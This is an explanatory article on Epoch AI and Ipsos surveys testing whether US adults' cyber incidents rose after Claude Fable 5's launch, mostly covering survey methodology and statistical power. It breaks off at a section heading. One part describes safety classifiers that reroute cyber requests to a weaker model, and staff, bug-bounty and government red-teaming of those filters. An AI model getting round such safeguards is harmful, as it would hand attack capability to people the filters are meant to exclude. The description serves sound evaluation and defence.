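# The Epoch AI and Ipsos polls on cyber incidents after the launch of Claude Fable 5

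## What was reported, by whom, and why Claude Fable 5 was the reference point

The research institute Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran two surveys of US adults on cyber incidents, one in June 2026 and one in September 2026. A cyber incident is, broadly, an event that harms or breaks into a computer system, an account or data, but the polls covered only the events listed in the question. Yafah Edelman compared the two surveys in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* and found no detectable increase in the share of adults experiencing such incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. Epoch AI had the analysis online by 11 November 2026.

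Edelman's full title says US adults are "no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 ...", while the subtitle reports "no detectable increase". The title means that the risk did not go up, whereas the subtitle means only that no increase was detected, which would be true even if the risk rose by an amount too small for two samples to reveal.

### Epoch AI and Ipsos

Epoch AI studies how AI is developing and how it affects the economy and society. It keeps public datasets on AI models, data centres, chip sales and AI companies, builds tests of what models can do, and polls Americans on how they use AI. The cyber analysis is one of its Data Insights, short pieces that each report one result. Others cover the growth of the largest data centres and the share of US output that goes into computing infrastructure.

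*The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter Epoch AI sent out three days after Fable 5 launched, ranked the model first on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The same issue introduced a public database of newly disclosed software flaws and an essay on whether the hacking abilities of Anthropic's strongest models were overhyped. Epoch AI was therefore following the cyber question from launch week onward, and not all the numbers it published were reassuring. Its database shows a steep rise in disclosed flaws over the months that the polls cover.

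Ipsos provided the respondents, and another Epoch AI survey from the same autumn shows most clearly how it does this. *Polling on AI usage* (2026) surveyed 2,015 US adults between 9 and 11 October through the KnowledgePanel omnibus, a regular Ipsos survey on which several clients can place questions. KnowledgePanel is a probability-based panel, meaning a standing group of respondents recruited by random selection. According to Ipsos's description in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the company draws addresses at random from the US Postal Service's list and invites the adults living there by mail, then follows up with a reminder postcard, another letter and sometimes a phone call. It gives households without an internet connection a web-enabled device and free internet service.

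This kind of recruitment is worth the expense for a question about cyber incidents. People who volunteer for online surveys presumably spend more time online than most, and so have more accounts and devices that can be attacked. A panel of volunteers could overstate the share of victims, and the error could change from one survey to the next as the volunteers change. The cyber polls probably used the same panel as the October survey, and if so, they avoided the worst of this problem.

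### Why a rise seemed likely

The reasons for expecting more incidents go back to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find flaws in software and build attacks on them without human help, and judged it too dangerous for public release. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, roughly 50 organisations had access, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike. They received the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers could use them.

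To support the decision, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16. To attack a program through a flaw, someone has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner does not want. Mythos Preview also turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working exploits, and in another case it combined four separate flaws into a single attack on a web browser.

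Anthropic warned in the April announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his weblog. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) records that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and a cyber version, GPT-5.5-cyber, on 7 May. It also records that OpenAI claimed advanced cybersecurity skills for both models and opened a programme for trusted partners much like Anthropic's.

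Both companies' programmes were meant to give defenders a head start with the new models. In a separate analysis of severe flaws, Epoch AI (2026) described the aim as hardening critical software before malicious actors had similarly capable models. The expectation of a rise in incidents comes from the same reasoning. If attackers obtained such a model while many flaws were still open, more attacks would succeed, and with enough victims among the general public, a national survey should begin to detect them.

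Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), a first reaction to the April news, called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. The suspicion is partly fair, since the most striking examples came from the company that stood to gain from them, but outside analysis gave it only partial support. In an essay featured in Epoch AI's June newsletter, Timothée Chauvin and several Epoch AI researchers reviewed the public evidence. They found it unclear whether Mythos was ahead of the existing trend in discovering flaws, but judged it a big jump in exploiting them. Exploitation is what matters to ordinary people, because a flaw harms them only when someone exploits it.

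### A public version of a restricted model

Claude Fable 5 came out two months after the Mythos announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as Anthropic's first Mythos-class model for general use. On the same day, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anyone who had taken the April warnings at face value had reason to watch this date, because Anthropic was now selling the public the successor to a model it had held back as too dangerous for them.

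However, Anthropic sold a restricted version. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one underlying model that differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, automatic filters that look for certain topics in a conversation, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When the cybersecurity filter detects such a topic, Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and weaker Anthropic model, answers instead of Fable 5. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gives it only to partners it has vetted.

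The filters greatly reduce hacking ability. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 and modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5, with its filters on, performs about as well as Opus 4.8. The filters rarely intervene in most other work. Early data that Anthropic gave to Fortune (2026) indicated that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions used only the model's own responses. The remaining sessions, at most 5%, are a poor measure of how many people were attempting attacks, because the filters react to topics and Anthropic expected them to catch some harmless requests.

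It is harder to establish how well the filters resist a determined attacker. Anthropic had its staff try to break them, paid outsiders to do the same through a bug bounty, and gave access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic concluded that getting past the cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. This is the developer's assessment of its own product, although outside testers contributed to it.

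If Anthropic had released Mythos 5 without restrictions, a flat rate of incidents afterwards would have been evidence that even a very capable hacking model does little harm to the general public within a few months. With Fable 5, a flat rate could also mean that most would-be attackers never got access to the model's hacking ability and received only the help that Opus 4.8 would have given them anyway. The polls cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a reader who takes the result as reassurance about AI hacking in general is assuming the first.

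### Where the two polls fall

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. It was responding to a US government order, issued under export control rules, to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement between the company and the administration as a fragile truce.

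| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the public use Fable 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | No |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | No |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models | No |
| June | Epoch AI and Ipsos run the first poll | On four days of the month at most |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 | Yes |
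| September | Epoch AI and Ipsos run the second poll | Yes |
| By 11 November | Epoch AI publishes the comparison | Yes |

Whether the June poll is a true "before" measurement depends on its exact dates, and Edelman's subtitle gives only the month. The title's phrase "than when Claude Fable 5 launched" would fit a poll taken before, during or after the launch. Interviews that ended by 8 June would have preceded the launch, those between 9 and 12 June would have coincided with it, and later ones would have followed it, though at a time when nobody outside Anthropic's control could use the model. The October survey took three days, so a June survey of similar length could have fallen within any one of these periods or across two.

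The June figure is a reasonable baseline for Fable 5 even if the poll came slightly after the launch. Whichever days in June the interviews took place, the public had been able to use Fable 5 on at most four calendar days by then. A question about incidents asks people to look back over some stretch of time, the recall period. If that period was a month, those four days were a small part of it, and attackers would have needed to learn the new model, get around its filters and reach their victims within the same few days. The launch days would make up much of the recall period only if it was very short, about a week.

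The June poll comes rather late as a baseline for strong hacking models in general. By then, Mythos Preview had been with its partners for at least two months, and GPT-5.5 had been out since April. If AI had already pushed incidents up during the spring and they had stayed at that higher level, the June and September polls would have shown no change. Ruling this out would have required a survey with the same question from March or earlier.

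The September poll has a different complication, because Fable 5 had by then been back on sale for two to three months, depending on the day. That gave any effect more time to appear, but it also gave other developments time to influence the results. By 1 September Anthropic had issued a system card for the next versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, whose cyber abilities it described as the strongest of any models it had released. Fable 5.1 kept most of the earlier restrictions but allowed users to search for flaws in source code. Edelman's comparison therefore uses the launch of Fable 5 only as a date. The change between June and September includes the effects of everything else that happened to American computers, accounts and data over the summer, including the arrival of newer models and the repairs that defenders made with the restricted models.

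## What people were asked and what they answered

The title and subtitle of Edelman's analysis give the result of comparing June with September, but not the two percentages or the intervals around them. They also omit the question's wording, the events it listed, its recall period, the exact fieldwork dates, the number of respondents in each wave and any breakdown by type of incident.

Those details determine how much the result means. The headline would fit a share of 5% in both months or 60% in both months. A figure like 5% would probably come from a question about serious events, such as a thief emptying a bank account, while a figure like 60% would suggest a question broad enough to include a suspicious text message. More capable attackers could empty more bank accounts, but they could hardly increase the share of people who get suspicious messages, because nearly everyone gets them already.

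### The wording in Epoch AI's other polls

Ipsos also ran polls for Epoch AI in July and October 2026 about how people use AI, and their documentation shows how small decisions can affect the results. Ipsos (2026) began the July poll with 1,747 adults, kept the 1,106 who had jobs, and removed three of those for poor data quality. The survey was in English. If the cyber polls were too, neither wave covers adults who could not answer in English, and the polls would have largely missed, for example, a summer of successful scams aimed at Spanish speakers.

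For the October survey, Epoch AI changed "past week" in its earlier questions to "past 7 days" and warned that such changes may affect how people answer from one wave to the next. On a Thursday, for example, some people will take "the past week" to mean the days since Monday. Wording changes can affect answers even more when the question is about cyber incidents. Adding a common event to the list between June and September would have raised the September share, and dropping one would have lowered it, regardless of what had happened to people's accounts. Edelman's comparison is reliable only if both waves used the same question.

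Epoch AI also defined "AI service" for its October respondents and gave ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as examples. "Cyber incident" needs a definition even more. The phrase comes from IT departments and insurers, and respondents left to interpret it themselves might think of a hacked email account or an internet outage.

Epoch AI keeps people who skip a question in its base, so a skipped answer has the same effect as a "no" on the share who say yes. In October it also added a fictitious AI service to its lists to catch inattentive respondents, and nobody selected it. This kind of check is especially useful for rare events. If 3% of adults had suffered a certain kind of attack and 1% of respondents ticked every box without reading, careless answers would account for about a quarter of the reported victims.

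### How the wording sets the level

On 25 June, in the same month as the first cyber poll, the Associated Press-NORC Center published a survey about scams. The center is a partnership between the news agency and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. According to AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 58% of adults receive calls, messages or online advertisements every day that they suspect are scams, and 92% encounter scam attempts at least monthly. The most common types involve package deliveries and banks, loans or credit cards. A quarter of adults said scammers had obtained their personal information, and 17% had given scammers money.

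All of these figures come from one survey, so the gap between 92% and 17% comes from the events people were asked about, not from differences between samples. Those events ranged from noticing a suspicious message to losing money. A pollster could truthfully describe either figure as the share of Americans with experience of scams.

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and surveys consumers, found nearly the same two figures a few months earlier. Its *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that about nine in ten Americans had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted digital scam, and that 17% had fallen victim to one. It counted people as victims if they had lost money, even if they got it back because of how they had paid. NORC interviewed 4,682 adults for the report between 13 March and 10 April through AmeriSpeak, a probability-based panel.

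AP-NORC and Consumer Reports both found 17%, but with somewhat different definitions. One counted people who gave money away, and the other counted anyone who lost money to a scam, even if they got a refund. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that questions about lost money get fairly stable answers, probably because people usually know whether money has left their account. A survey by Iris Powered by Generali, a company that sells identity protection, shows that exposure is much vaguer.

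Iris Powered by Generali's *Iris 2026 ICC Survey Highlights Consumer Gap* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans had been exposed to a scam in the past 12 months, the survey's recall period, and that 26% had fallen victim. The company surveyed 1,015 adults in March, according to The Paypers' *Iris 2026 ICC Survey*.

| Survey | Date in 2026 | Event | Period given with the finding | Share of adults |
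|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Published 25 June | Met a suspected scam attempt | Every day | 58% |
| AP-NORC | Published 25 June | Met a suspected scam attempt | At least once a month | 92% |
| AP-NORC | Published 25 June | Gave a scammer personal information | None | About 25% |
| AP-NORC | Published 25 June | Gave a scammer money | None | 17% |
| Consumer Reports | 13 March to 10 April | Met a cyberattack or attempted scam | None | About 90% |
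| Consumer Reports | 13 March to 10 April | Lost money to a scam, with or without a refund | None | 17% |
| Iris Powered by Generali | March | Met a scam | 12 months | 69% |
| Iris Powered by Generali | March | Fell victim to a scam | 12 months | 26% |

These results cannot all be literally true. If 92% of adults encounter a scam attempt every month, then at least 92% must have encountered one in the past year, yet Iris found only 69%. The 23-point gap is far too large to be sampling error in national surveys of the usual size. Most likely, people understood the questions differently. AP-NORC's finding covers anything a person suspected of being a scam, including an advertisement, whereas some of Iris's respondents may not have counted the junk messages they delete without thinking.

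Iris found more victims in a single year than the other two surveys found with no stated time limit, although a longer period should in principle capture many more. Part of the reason may be that a person can be a victim without losing money. Only 70% of identity theft victims in the Iris survey reported a financial loss. Iris also has a commercial interest in a high figure. The wording and sample made more difference here than the length of the recall period.

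News reports can also change the meaning of a survey result by rewording it. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* described the 17% in the Consumer Reports survey as people who had lost money to a "digital security breach", but Consumer Reports had counted people who lost money to scams. Someone who pays a fake online shop for shoes that never arrive has lost money to a scam without a security breach. The distinction matters for Fable 5 because Anthropic and its critics were mainly worried about the model's ability to break into software. If the cyber polls counted mostly scams, a flat result provides little evidence about break-ins.

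A list of specific events can still include some that don't involve computers. The types of scam in the Iris results include phone calls (36%), phishing emails (31%), phishing text messages (29%), social media scams (27%), online shopping scams (21%) and direct mail scams (13%). Phishing messages are fraudulent messages meant to extract passwords or money. Direct mail scams arrive on paper, so an improvement in an AI model's hacking skills would probably not affect how many people report them.

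Edelman's subtitle refers to adults "experiencing" cyber incidents, which fits events like losing money or giving away personal information better than it fits receiving a message. If that is what the subtitle means, the closest comparisons are the figures between 17% and 26%. But it could also cover a broader list, and the percentages for the cyber polls cannot be inferred from any of these surveys.

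The share of adults affected shows how many people were victims, but not how many incidents occurred. If attackers had hit the same people repeatedly over the summer, the number of incidents would have risen while the share of victims stayed the same. In the Iris survey, 8% of the victims, or about 2% of all adults, had fallen for scams more than once in the year. A poll that asks only whether something happened would also miss a shift from small losses to large ones. Among Iris's victims of identity theft, 32% lost at least $500 and 7% lost at least $5,000.

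These other surveys also cannot replace the September poll as evidence about Fable 5. NORC finished the Consumer Reports interviews about scams by 10 April, two months before the launch. Consumer Reports and its partners published their report on 1 October, according to Aspen Digital's *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), and CBS News introduced the findings by saying that AI was causing digital fraud to skyrocket. A single survey also measures only the level at one time, and finding a change requires asking the same question again, as Epoch AI and Ipsos did.

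### How self-reports go wrong

All of these surveys depend on people's own accounts of what happened to them. Some victims will fail to report an incident, and some people who had no incident will report one. Let p be the true share of victims among adults, s the proportion of victims who say yes, and f the proportion of everyone else who say yes. The poll will then find, apart from sampling error:

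reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s and f stay the same from June to September, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by (s − f). In an invented example, the true share of victims rises from 10% to 12%, 70% of victims say yes (s), and 5% of everyone else also say yes (f). The reported share then rises from 11.5% to 12.8%, an increase of 1.3 points instead of 2.

Constant errors therefore distort the level and also shrink the change, by about a third in this example, which makes it harder to detect. Errors that vary between the waves can distort the change more. If the proportion of victims who say yes fell from 70% to 59% over the summer, the same rise from 10% to 12% would disappear completely from the results.

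#### Victims who do not know

A thief can copy a customer's password from a company's database without the customer noticing. The company may discover the theft months later and send a letter, or it may never find out. Malicious software can also run on a home computer without obvious symptoms. These undetected incidents lower s. If they make up the same proportion of all incidents in June and September, they reduce both shares and the difference between them.

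But the proportion might have changed, and this is the most serious of the errors for Edelman's comparison. If a stronger model mainly helps attackers break into systems quietly, it adds incidents that people learn about late. Someone whose data was stolen in August could honestly have answered no in September, while a person who loses money to a fake shop will usually notice within weeks.

Late discovery can also produce a false rise. If a large company had sent millions of letters in August about a theft from the previous winter, many people would have learned of an old incident just before the September poll. Edelman detected no rise, so such letters would matter only if they had hidden a real fall, or if they had gone out before the June poll and raised the baseline.

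#### Events that seem more recent than they were

People often remember an event as more recent than it was, an error that survey researchers call telescoping. For example, someone asked in June about the past three months might report that their card details were stolen, even though the theft happened in February. Telescoping raises the reported share in both waves, by about the same amount if the rate of incidents is steady.

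If incidents really increased, telescoping would also hide part of the increase. Some respondents in September would report incidents that happened in the spring, before the public could use Fable 5, and this would pull the September share back towards the June share, much as a longer recall period would. Researchers can reduce the effect with a survey that interviews the same people in both waves and discards any incident they reported the first time.

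Forgetting instead lowers both shares, mostly by removing minor incidents. A person who spent ten minutes replacing a bank card may forget it by the autumn, while someone who lost $5,000 will remember. Forgetting would therefore hide a rise in small frauds more easily than a rise in serious ones.

#### Attempts that people count as incidents

A respondent who has just deleted a fake message about a package may well count it as a cyber incident. More than nine in ten adults encounter scam attempts every month, so even a small tendency to count them would greatly inflate the reported share. If 10% of adults were real victims and one in ten of the others counted an attempt, the reported share would be 19%, and nearly half of those who said yes would have suffered no harm.

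The confusion would also make the poll less sensitive to a change, since it increases f and so reduces (s − f). A question that deliberately included attempts would be even less sensitive. Since 92% of people already encounter an attempt each month, that share has almost no room to grow, and scammers could send twice as many messages without changing it noticeably. A question about how often people receive such messages would have more room, since AP-NORC's figure for daily attempts is only 58%.

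If attempted attacks increased between June and September, any effect on the reported share would tend to be upward, because more people would see a convincing fake message and some would count it as a successful attack. Mistaking attempts for successful attacks is therefore a poor explanation for a missed rise, unless attempts became less frequent or people got better at telling the two apart.

#### Shame

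Some scam victims are too embarrassed to admit they were fooled, even in an anonymous survey. KnowledgePanel members answer on a screen, when they choose. Ipsos argues in its description of the panel for Pew Research Center that this minimises social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Ipsos is describing its own product, but the reasoning is sound, since it is easier to tick a box than to tell a stranger on the phone about losing thousands of dollars to a fake romance.

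Any remaining shame about admitting an incident will lower the reported rates in both waves, and there is little reason to think that Americans became more ashamed between June and September. Shame could therefore hide a rise only if the mix of incidents changed. Sending one's savings to an impostor is more embarrassing than having a fraudulent charge on a credit card. If AI mainly increased embarrassing scams, the additional victims would be less willing than average to answer yes, and the poll would understate the increase.

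#### The questions that came before

What respondents read earlier in a survey can affect how they understand a question and what they remember. Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026), which NORC ran in May, grouped its questions into blocks by topic and randomized their order, except that the block on cyber readiness always came last. All respondents therefore reached that block after the same topics, although those topics can differ from one survey to the next.

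An omnibus survey like the one Epoch AI used in October makes this harder to control, because the other clients' questions change. If Epoch AI put its cyber questions in an omnibus, another client's questions about bank fraud might have come just before them in one wave but not the other. That could help people remember incidents and raise s, or make them suspect that an ordinary computer fault was an attack and raise f. If this happened only in June, the baseline would have been too high and could have hidden a real rise.

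### Fear and experience

Americans expect much more trouble from AI hacking than they report in their own lives. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% said there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Majorities in every age group and across party lines agreed. Fewer saw a high risk of the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%), growing economic inequality (54%) or human extinction (33%). Ipsos conducted this poll on KnowledgePanel too.

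That 73% is consistent with a flat rate of incidents. The ABC question was about what the growth of AI might do to secure systems, which most people would take to mean banks, hospitals or the government. The cyber polls were about what had already happened to the adults polled. Someone can expect an AI to break into a power company without having had a cyber incident of their own that summer.

Among the people Iris surveyed, 73% were extremely or very concerned about the malicious use of AI, but only 9% said they had encountered an AI-driven scam. While 84% said they felt secure using their own devices, 64% were extremely or very concerned about a hack. The 9% figure for scams is probably too low, because victims usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI model wrote a message. Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort told CBS News that before AI, personalising 50 phishing messages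 was too much work. People fooled by a well-personalised message may be the least likely to report an AI scam, because the message does not look machine-written.

Concern was also widespread before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026) reports that 71% of US adults surveyed between 17 and 23 February thought greater use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and only 3% thought it would make it more secure. Iris did its survey in March. The 73% in October is therefore weak evidence that the summer's hacking models frightened people who had not been worried before. The questions in these surveys differ too much to show whether concern grew.

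If concern grew between June and September, it could have affected the cyber polls in two ways. Nervous people are quicker to interpret a strange login message or a slow computer as an attack, which would have raised the share of people reporting one in September. They may also have changed their passwords and stopped answering unknown callers, which would have kept the share down by blocking some attacks that would have succeeded in June.

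## How the sample becomes a national estimate, and how large a rise it could miss

Each wave reached only a small sample of adults, so the June and September shares would have differed a little by chance even if every respondent had answered accurately. This variation can obscure a real rise. The size of the rise that the polls could miss depends mostly on the number of respondents and on how unequally the survey weights their answers.

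Epoch AI has published its full method for the AI-usage polls of March and October 2026, both run with Ipsos on KnowledgePanel, so calculations for those polls can use actual figures. The cyber polls probably used the same method, though Edelman's title and subtitle do not confirm it. Any calculation comparing the June and September cyber polls has to assume a sample size and a starting share.

### From a postal address to a weight

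According to its description for Pew Research Center, Ipsos sorts the addresses on the postal list into groups, or strata, using other data it holds about each address, and then samples at random within each group. It tries to recruit everyone aged 13 or over in each selected household. New members fill in a short demographic questionnaire, so Ipsos knows their age, education and income before they take any client's survey.

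Ipsos uses that knowledge to correct the sample before the interviews start. It weights panel members so that the weighted panel matches Census Bureau figures, then makes each member's chance of selection proportional to their weight. For example, if adults without a high school diploma made up 10% of the population but only 5% of the panel, each of them would get a weight of about 2 and would be twice as likely as the average member to receive a given survey. They would then make up about 10% of the people invited.

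Some of the people invited never answer, and they are not a random group, so Ipsos weights the sample again after the interviews. For the March usage poll, Ipsos (2026) adjusted the sample to match targets for gender by age, race and ethnicity, region, metropolitan status, education, household income, 2024 vote choice and party identification. Most of the targets came from the Current Population Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey.

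Weighting can correct an imbalance between groups, such as a shortage of young men, but not a difference within a group between people who answer surveys and people who don't. If the young men who answer have fewer cyber incidents than those who don't, giving their answers more weight leaves the error in place. None of the variables on the March list measures how much time people spend online or how many accounts they have.

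The invitations could cause a problem of this kind. Ipsos emails panel members a link to each new survey. Someone who lost money to a phishing email in August may have stopped clicking on links in emails, and someone whose email account was hijacked may not have seen the invitation. The effect is probably small, because members can also find their surveys on a personal web page and most know the sender well. But if more victims missed the survey for these reasons in September than in June, that would have lowered the September share, and the margin of error would not have reflected this.

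### The weighted share and the effective sample size

Once every respondent has a weight, the national estimate is a simple ratio:

weighted share = (sum of the weights of those who said yes) ÷ (sum of all weights)

In an invented sample of 1,000 people, half have a weight of 1.5 and half have a weight of 0.5. If 12% of the first half and 8% of the second half report an incident, the unweighted share is 10%. The weighted share is 11%, because the group with more incidents has the larger weight.

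Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, since the result leans on the answers of fewer people. Epoch AI measures the loss with a formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the invented sample, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 1,250 = 800. This means the 1,000 interviews give an estimate as precise as one from 800 equally weighted interviews. Survey researchers call the ratio of the actual sample size to the effective one, here 1.25, the design effect.

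Ipsos reports a design effect of 1.02 for the March poll. Its 2,021 interviews therefore give about the same precision as 1,980 equally weighted ones, and a typical weight differed from the average by about 14%. The design effect is low largely because Ipsos selects its samples so that the people who receive a survey already resemble the population, so little weighting is needed.

Even on other good panels, the effective sample can fall much further below the number of interviews. The Consumer Reports survey on scams had 4,682 interviews and a margin of error of 1.91 points, which corresponds to an effective sample of about 2,630. It had more than twice as many interviews as the March usage poll, but its effective sample was only a third larger. To judge how precise the cyber polls were, a reader therefore needs the effective sample size, or at least the design effect, as well as the number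 of respondents.

The design effect measures how unequal the final weights are, so a low value is not evidence that a sample is unbiased. A panel with no victims of cybercrime could still have a design effect of 1.02.

Epoch AI also publishes a standard error for each share, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. It squares each respondent's contribution to the error and adds the squares up:

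variance = n ÷ (n − 1) × sum of [weight × (answer − weighted share)]² ÷ (sum of the weights)²

An answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, n is the number of respondents, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. This formula accounts for which respondents gave which answer, whereas Kish's uses only the weights. The two results are usually close. In the invented sample, the standard error is 1.13 points by this formula and 1.11 points by Kish's. This formula gives the larger figure because the people with larger weights also had more incidents.

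The documentation justifies the formula by describing KnowledgePanel as unstratified and unclustered, but Ipsos told Pew Research Center that it stratifies its addresses and recruits whole households. Stratifying normally makes estimates slightly more precise, so ignoring it is cautious. Recruiting whole households makes them less precise, because a married couple could both report the same theft from a joint account, but a national sample of 2,000 is unlikely to include both spouses from many households.

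### A confidence interval, step by step

For its charts Epoch AI uses 90% Wilson intervals, which take their name from the statistician Edwin Wilson. With p for the weighted share, n for the effective sample size and z for 1.645, the value that produces a 90% interval, the calculation is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In the March poll, 3% of adults had used Anthropic's Claude in the past week. A cyber incident reported by 3% of adults would have the same interval, because the formula uses only the share and the effective sample size, n. With n at 1,980, z²/n is 0.00137, and half of that is 0.00068. The centre is (0.03 + 0.00068) ÷ 1.00137, or 3.06%. The square root is 0.00386, which gives a half-width of 0.63 percentage points. The interval runs from 2.4% to 3.7%.

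The margin of error that Ipsos printed for the same poll, 2.2 points, is much wider because Ipsos uses 95% confidence and quotes the margin for a share near 50%, where sampling error is largest. Applying that margin to a rare incident would greatly overstate the uncertainty in percentage points. For a share of 3%, the 95% margin is only about 0.75 points, though that is still a quarter of the share.

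Epoch AI adopted Wilson intervals only in August 2026. According to the changelog for the March data, it had previously added and subtracted a multiple of the standard error, which could give small groups an interval with a negative lower bound or zero width. If one person in a group of 100 reports an incident, the old method gives a range from −0.7% to 2.7%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 4.4%. If nobody does, the old method gives exactly 0%, with no allowance for sampling error, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 2.6%. A cyber poll that splits its results by type of incident or by age group would soon reach numbers this small.

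### The smallest rise that two waves would usually detect

A comparison of June with September has more uncertainty than either month alone, because both estimates contain sampling error. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where 1 stands for June and 2 for September. As an illustration, assume an effective sample of 1,500 in each wave. This is somewhat below what the March poll achieved, but the July usage poll started from only 1,747 adults. If the share is about 10% in both months, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points. A test at the usual 5% level would count a difference as a real change if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors, or 2.1 points.

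The polls would still miss a true rise of 2.1 points about half the time, because a rise of that size is right at the threshold and the observed difference is as likely to fall below it as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true rise must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, which is itself 1.96 standard errors. Adding the two gives the common rule of thumb that the minimum detectable rise is about 2.8 standard errors.

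This comes to 3.1 points for a starting share of 10%, a relative rise of 31%, and 1.7 points for a starting share of 3%, a relative rise of 58%. Rare incidents are harder to track because few respondents report them. Three percent of 1,500 is 45 people, and chance alone can easily add or remove ten.

The rule slightly understates the problem, since it uses the June share for both waves. When a small share rises, its sampling error grows too. Allowing for this raises the two minimums to 3.3 and 2.0 points, so the 45 people in June would have to become 75 in September. On the same basis, and with 80% power at the 5% level, the minimum detectable rises for several starting shares and effective sample sizes are:

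| Share in June | 1,500 per wave | 1,980 per wave | 4,400 per wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.0 points (67%) | 1.7 points (57%) | 1.1 points (37%) |
| 6% | 2.7 points (44%) | 2.3 points (38%) | 1.5 points (25%) |
| 10% | 3.3 points (33%) | 2.8 points (28%) | 1.9 points (19%) |
| 17% | 4.0 points (24%) | 3.5 points (20%) | 2.3 points (14%) |

The middle column matches the March usage poll. The right-hand column is roughly what Ipsos can deliver when a client pays for more interviews. For a Reuters poll on KnowledgePanel, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,531 adults between 3 and 8 June, finishing the day before Anthropic launched Fable 5, and reported a margin of error of 1.5 points. A cyber question on that survey would have been a good baseline. Halving the smallest detectable rise takes about four times as many people. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take nearly 15,000 effective interviews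 in each wave.

One percentage point represents about 2.5 million US adults, based on the rounded figures in Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026). That study, conducted with the Stop Scams Alliance, estimated that 6% of US adults, or 15 million people, were victims of financial scams in 2025. With 1,500 effective interviews per wave and a starting share of 6%, the minimum detectable rise of 2.7 points therefore amounts to between 6 and 7 million additional victims.

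The polls could detect smaller rises, but they probably wouldn't. If the true share rose from 10% to 11%, adding 2.5 million victims, two waves of 1,500 respondents would detect the change only about 15% of the time. They would detect a two-point rise a little under half the time.

Errors in people's answers raise these minimums further. If 70% of victims and 5% of everyone else say yes, as in the earlier example, and each wave has 1,500 effective interviews, the true share would have to rise from 10% to about 15% before the polls would usually detect the increase.

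How Edelman decided what was detectable also matters. Epoch AI's charts show a 90% interval around each share, and readers often check whether two such intervals overlap. For two equally large waves, the intervals separate only when the difference exceeds about 2.3 times its standard error, which corresponds to a test at the 2% level, stricter than the usual 5%. With 1,500 people per wave, a rise from 10% to 12.4% would pass a 5% test, but the two intervals, 8.8% to 11.3% and 11.1% to 13.9%, would still overlap. Testing the difference between the waves directly would avoid this problem.

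Rounding can also hide a change. Ipsos publishes shares as whole percentages, so "3%" in both months could mean 2.5% in June and 3.4% in September, a rise of more than a third. Epoch AI lets anyone download the individual answers from its usage polls and recompute the shares without rounding. With a similar file for the cyber polls, readers could answer most of the questions about precision.

### How a long recall period dilutes a rise

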